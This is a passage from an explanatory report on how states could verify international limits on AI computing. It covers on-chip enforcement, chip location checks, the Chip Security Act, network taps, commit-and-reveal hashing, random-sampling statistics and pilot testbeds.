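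In a verification-only agreement, the device only reports, and governments decide how to respond. Their response may come after the model already exists, since Shavit's example is designed to catch a training run within 30 days of its end. In an agreement that devices also enforce, the parties load rules into every device, and the device blocks any run that breaks them. The parties don't have to agree on sanctions afterward, but anyone who can change the rules, or knows of a flaw in the processor, may be able to shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Aarne and Petrie's safeguards include requiring consensus among designated approvers before the rules change.

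Both kinds of agreement need hardware that rival states can trust. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security features are good enough, because chip companies rush products to market and their customers can't easily judge how secure they are. An open design would help, but a state might still suspect a deliberate weakness that its experts had missed. Such suspicions have arisen before, including speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

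Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock down whenever the two disagreed. This would stop one bloc from using a backdoor to hide its violations. They think it might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost, which they consider tolerable. It might also let a bloc disable its rival's chips by making its own processor disagree. A device that only reported, without locking down, would not create this risk.

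The parties would also have to oversee the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every thousand finished devices in detail, which would give a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. For a batch of 3,830, enough for the run in Shavit's example, the chance would be about 98 percent. Both figures assume that the tests detect any compromised device that is sampled. Sampling is far less useful against the theft of a powerful model, because a thief may need to compromise only one device.

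### The H20 dispute

The fear of remote control became a diplomatic issue on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. Washington had agreed only weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown features.

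Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have kill switches, because hackers could exploit them too. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls.

The Chinese accusation remains unproven, but the American proposals it referred to were real. Reuters (2025) reported that on 15 May 2025 eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to include location-verification technology in their chips before exporting them. Earlier, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters of plans for a bill that would also prevent chips from starting up without a proper export license. Given these proposals, a Chinese official could worry about what later chips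 might contain even without finding a backdoor in the H20.

### Location checks

The main technical proposal is to locate chips by timing signals. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Several servers can narrow the area. This gives a rough location, probably enough to identify the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The article also relays a report that Google's parent company tracks its own AI chips in a similar way.

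CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published by a Georgetown University research center in September 2026, judges such a system feasible at a "non-trivial cost". The system would produce leads on smuggling that inspectors would have to investigate in person. CSET also finds significant shortcomings that it believes have received too little attention. For an AI treaty, location checks would help only with the directory of chips. They can suggest that a chip has left the data center where it belongs, but not what it has been computing.

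The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the bill's requirements are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on Foster's account. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company made the tool compulsory at the end of November 2026 for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United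 States. The software is no longer optional for those customers, which weakens the distinction that Reber drew.

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and in November Congress was negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defense bill. In early December Senator Jim Banks was still urging colleagues to pass chip export controls through that bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose signal timing, on-site audits or other methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does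 not say that they must be random or at short notice. This criticism is sound, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. Shavit's formula also assumes that the Prover can't predict which chips the Verifier will choose.

Shavit's reply to the sovereignty objection is that the scheme, like nuclear arms control, works only while the Prover consents. A state that dislikes the terms can leave, although the others would draw conclusions from its exit. The logging would not require remote access, because the hashes can stay on a chip with no outside connection until an inspector arrives. This is a good answer for a treaty that both sides have negotiated, with firmware that both have examined, but not for the Chip Security Act, under which one government would set conditions on the chips that another country's companies buy. Chinese experts quoted in Global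 Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) accuse Washington of stretching the definition of national security to justify tighter chip controls, and expect the pressure to speed up China's shift to domestic chips.

After that shift, American location rules would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. A treaty would also have to cover Chinese chips, and American inspectors would have as much reason to suspect their firmware as Beijing has to suspect Nvidia's. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. The Oxford report argues for putting the verification hardware outside the chip, so that neither side has to rely on the chip's manufacturer.

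## Verification by outside devices and a jointly run data center

Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including scattered training runs, fast-improving algorithms, secret military uses of AI, and future treaties that might have to regulate even those secret uses in detail. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work if some of them never arise. Even under these conditions, they estimate that states could verify rules on data-center computing after about five years of serious effort. This is still a forecast, since nobody has built the whole system. They add that without political will, AI computing will stay largely unverifiable.

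Some agreements need much less. States that pool chips or money in a joint institution can usually see how these are used, so Harack and colleagues consider such projects verifiable already. They are much more doubtful that agreements on AI-enabled weapons can be verified. Drones are harder to monitor than a data center, which stays in one place and has doors that inspectors can watch, and few armies would let a rival attach a monitoring device to a drone.

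Harack and colleagues object to new on-chip mechanisms on grounds of time and trust. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part, and the new chips would need several years to become a meaningful share of the world's stock. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A device that only records network traffic is simpler, so rivals could make it together in an older factory or test it after production. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might get off-chip devices designed, built and installed in as little as several months, but they also say the difficulty and cost of using network recorders at scale are unknown.

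### Commit first, reveal later

The scheme begins with the Prover's data center, where both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously so that no computation can bypass the recording equipment. While the Prover works, the equipment hashes the code, the model and the other data involved, and the Verifier receives only the hashes.

Later, the Prover takes the true data to a neutral data center, which the parties build, inspect and guard together and use only for verification. Machines there hash the data again and compare the results with the earlier hashes. If they match, agreed code checks, for example, whether a training run stayed below the limit, and only the result of that check leaves the building.

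This resembles Shavit's trusted cluster, but the Prover commits to far more of its activity as it happens, so it has less opportunity to invent a false training record afterward.

The hashes can come from confidential computing or from a recorder in the network. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let agreed code run on private data and reveal only the result. Some AI chips already have these features, so Harack and colleagues favor using them, though they doubt that states could add new ones quickly. Using both confidential computing and a recorder would give the Verifier two sources of evidence that do not depend on the same manufacturer.

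Confidential computing alone would not satisfy two great powers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that users must trust the chip's designer and its handling of the encryption keys. China has little reason to extend that trust after the dispute over Nvidia's H20. The technology also gives limited protection against someone with physical access to the machine, and current versions are usually impractical for the largest models. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China.

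The neutral data center has a different weakness, since it gathers the most valuable secrets of both sides in one building. If the agreement collapsed, the host country might try to keep what was inside. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for such a center among the research still to do.

### Code as an inspector

Human inspectors notice and remember things outside the scope of their inspection. A program can discard everything except the answer, and both sides can read its code before it runs. It can also work on a larger scale than any team of inspectors could.

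The Verifier may have secrets too. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a Prover that has seen the questions can train its model to pass the test. Harack therefore wants privacy for both sides.

But if a test is secret, the Prover can't be sure that it does only what the Verifier claims. The parties can restrict the output to a few permitted answers, which limits how much a dishonest test could disclose. Harack and colleagues also propose "meta-evaluations", which would examine a secret test and show that it serves its declared purpose, though they concede that these may never be perfect.

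The problem grows when the inspector is an AI model. Deciding whether a customer's request was part of a fraud takes judgment, unlike comparing two hashes. The Agentic Witnessing protocol has a language model read private files and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Harack argues that both parties can inspect verification code down to the byte. That is a good argument for a short program, but neither side could learn how a language model will judge an unusual case by reading its billions of weights. An agreement could use such models to flag suspicious records and leave disputed cases to people, although those people would then see some of the secrets.

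### A design without shared chips

Even a network recorder contains chips that one side may not trust. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system in which no digital chip needs the trust of both sides. Each side brings its own equipment and checks the other's. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build chips that both sides could trust for treaty inspections, and according to Cankaya they failed at anything beyond very simple circuits.

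The Verifier's recorders, called network taps, sit at the edge of a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips and hash all traffic entering or leaving the group. A glass splitter copies whatever a tap sends out, so the Prover sees exactly what the Verifier receives. The Prover then hashes its own copy of the traffic. If the two sets of hashes match, the tap has reported what it should and nothing more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a tap, in which processors from rival sides check each other's hashes.

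Later the Verifier chooses hashes at random, and the Prover must produce the traffic they were computed from. In Cankaya's preferred version, this happens in an isolated room on the Prover's premises, so the secrets never travel to a shared data center, even encrypted. The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each repeats the recorded computation and checks it against the rules, and a verdict leaves the room only if all the clusters agree.

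Repeating the work of a large model requires fast, complicated chips, which even their owner can't fully trust. Cankaya would give such a chip the inputs but withhold the answer the Prover claimed, so a compromised chip can't fabricate a match. A much simpler device would then compare the chip's answer with the Prover's.

Both sides still have to trust the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, but these contain no computing logic, and an inspector can examine a splitter under a microscope. The isolated room has a nuclear precedent in CIVET, a system that analyzed warhead radiation on simple hardware that both sides could inspect and showed the inspectors only a "go" or "no-go". A limit on the yield of very small nuclear tests would need similar equipment.

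The repeated computation has to match the original exactly. Shavit's test allowed a small difference, because AI chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. In Cankaya's system, these rounding differences might make clusters with different hardware disagree about an honest job, and a dishonest Prover could hide information in any differences the system tolerated. Cankaya has shown that software can reproduce the rounding exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters, provided the Prover records details such as the type of chip and how many requests it processed together. That is a small model by current standards, and the software was not built for speed.

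Training is harder to monitor than inference, the everyday use of a finished model, which leaves a large gap in verifying a treaty that limits training runs. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a self-contained group, and the requests and answers cross the tap in readable form. A training run may take up a whole data center, so the boundary would have to enclose all of it, or the taps would have to record the much heavier traffic between chips. Engineers are still studying whether taps can do this at a reasonable cost.

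### What random checks can find

The Verifier does not have to examine every job. If a share p of the recorded jobs breaks the rules, and a check always recognizes a violation, then n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an invented example, a Prover owns 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, and 0.1 percent of its recorded jobs break the rules. Checking 3,000 jobs would give a 95 percent chance of catching a violation (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), whether the Prover ran a million jobs or a billion. If all the jobs were the same size, the forbidden ones would use the equivalent of 100 chips. In a year those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the 280-billion-parameter training run in Shavit's example. A Prover that broke the rules in only 0.01 percent of its jobs would have a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 checks on any one day, but only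 a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 checks a day for ten days in a row.

If the Prover moves the forbidden jobs to chips that the Verifier does not know about, no tap records them, and three million checks of the recorded jobs would find nothing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites evidence that outsiders could detect a hidden site with the capacity of about 10,000 H100s, but acknowledges that the figure rests on a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study. A site less than half that size could complete the run in Shavit's example in 30 days. The checks can therefore catch violations only on chips in the Verifier's inventory, which has to come from factory records, satellites and spies.

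Because a small sample is enough, the Verifier may eventually be able to replace the isolated room with zero-knowledge proofs. In such a proof, the Prover shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data. These proofs are slow. The zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Even so, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the Verifier could conclude with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of the jobs broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

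### When a check fails

Hashes may fail to match because of cheating, a software error, or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Suppose, again hypothetically, that one honest job in 10,000 fails its check for technical reasons. At 3,000 checks a day, the Verifier would see about 110 such failures a year. Inspecting after each one would require far more inspections than Washington and Moscow were considering when they could not agree on whether to allow three a year or seven.

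The agreement would soon collapse if the Verifier treated every failure as a violation, but a cheater would have a ready excuse if the Verifier always accepted "technical fault" as an explanation. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the usual error rate before the system starts, and to agree on steps by which the Prover discloses more until the cause is clear. The Prover also needs protection, because the Verifier could design its equipment to fail deliberately, and each such failure could pass one bit of secret information. Cankaya suggests a fixed allowance of faults, beyond which the Verifier's equipment comes under suspicion. How an investigation would work is partly a political question, which the design leaves open.

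### The trials

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated part of this on existing hardware. According to Harack, they showed that several organizations could inspect code together and then run it on private data that they did not want to reveal to one another. Harack believes that regulators and companies could use the approach at scale today. However, Harack gives no figures for the size of the models or the cost, and the participants were cooperating. The demonstration supports using confidential computing to audit commercial AI, but it provides little evidence of how the technology would hold up against a hostile state.

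Two later projects are closer to what a treaty would need. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after the laboratory employees' July statement, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. As in Cankaya's design, taps record the traffic. A method called DiFR then reruns the declared model and tests statistically whether it produced the recorded answers.

 

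The startup Lucid Computing has the more demanding test plan. Its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses them for ordinary work. Over 18 months, Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. The institute decides how to attack the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad.

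Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent, to detect unauthorized moves of the chips and excessive network traffic, and to fix every serious vulnerability that testers find. The 10 percent margin would be too loose for a treaty if the errors all ran in one direction, since 10 percent of a 100,000-chip fleet is 10,000 chips. Lucid describes the testbed as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The testbed can't check undeclared chips, and nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

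Neither company's announcement includes test results. In an assessment of the field that Lucid relays, Amodo reports significant progress on the algorithms but rates physical security, tap installation and the security of the recomputation servers as not on track. Hostile testing of recomputation had not started.

### Better monitoring, better spying

Harack reasons that the United States and China could verify an AI treaty without revealing their secrets, because each would see only the result of an agreed computation. Daley accepts that a protocol can limit what its messages reveal, but worries about what a rival could learn from many messages combined. A long series of narrow reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. AI can combine such clues with satellite images, power use and hiring. A state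 also has to consider what future systems will extract from the reports it hands over today.

The hashes from Cankaya's taps, for example, hide the content of the traffic, but the number of hashes would probably rise and fall with the amount of traffic, so the Verifier might learn which groups of chips were busy. The Prover could hide this by adding dummy traffic, which would use some network capacity.

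Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears such inferences restricts its data, leaving its rival less certain and more eager for access. Domestic opponents then use the uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, so better analysis could make a deal harder to reach. Daley does not estimate the size of this effect, and on Coe and Vaynman's theory it matters only if the leaked information would help in a conflict. Knowing when a data center is busy is much less useful than having a copy of its best model. Harack's reasoning is convincing for infrequent, coarse reports, but less so for the continuous records that would catch a violation quickly.

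Checks in a neutral data center may come too late, because a state cannot prevent a forbidden training run if it learns of the run only after the rival has trained and copied the model. Daley wants evidence during training, and a way for the inspected state to audit what the other side collected, kept and disclosed.

Verification devices cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If the leading country expects a temporary lead in AI to become permanent, it has little reason to join an agreement that would give its rival warning. Harack and colleagues do not dispute that political will is necessary. They argue that verification can make possible a deal that both sides want but neither would otherwise risk signing.

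Even then, governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) concludes from nuclear history that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. Engineers can sensibly design for a worst case, as Harack and colleagues do, but a government that refuses every agreement with a conceivable loophole will never sign one.

### How much is ready

Baker and colleagues, in their RAND study, identify six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Combining the approaches is valuable because a cheater would have to defeat all of them at once. If three independent methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it seven times out of eight. This calculation assumes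 the methods work, and many are still unbuilt or untested.

Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), found that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. It recommends developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware, and building an incomplete verification system early so that states can close its gaps quickly if the political will appears. At the May 2026 workshop, Baker outlined a way to avoid fitting new equipment inside data centers, in which machines would answer challenges about the contents of their memory or prove that they had erased it.

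Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. It was published on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The paper discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary. The researchers caution that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will require more testing and the involvement of governments and industry.
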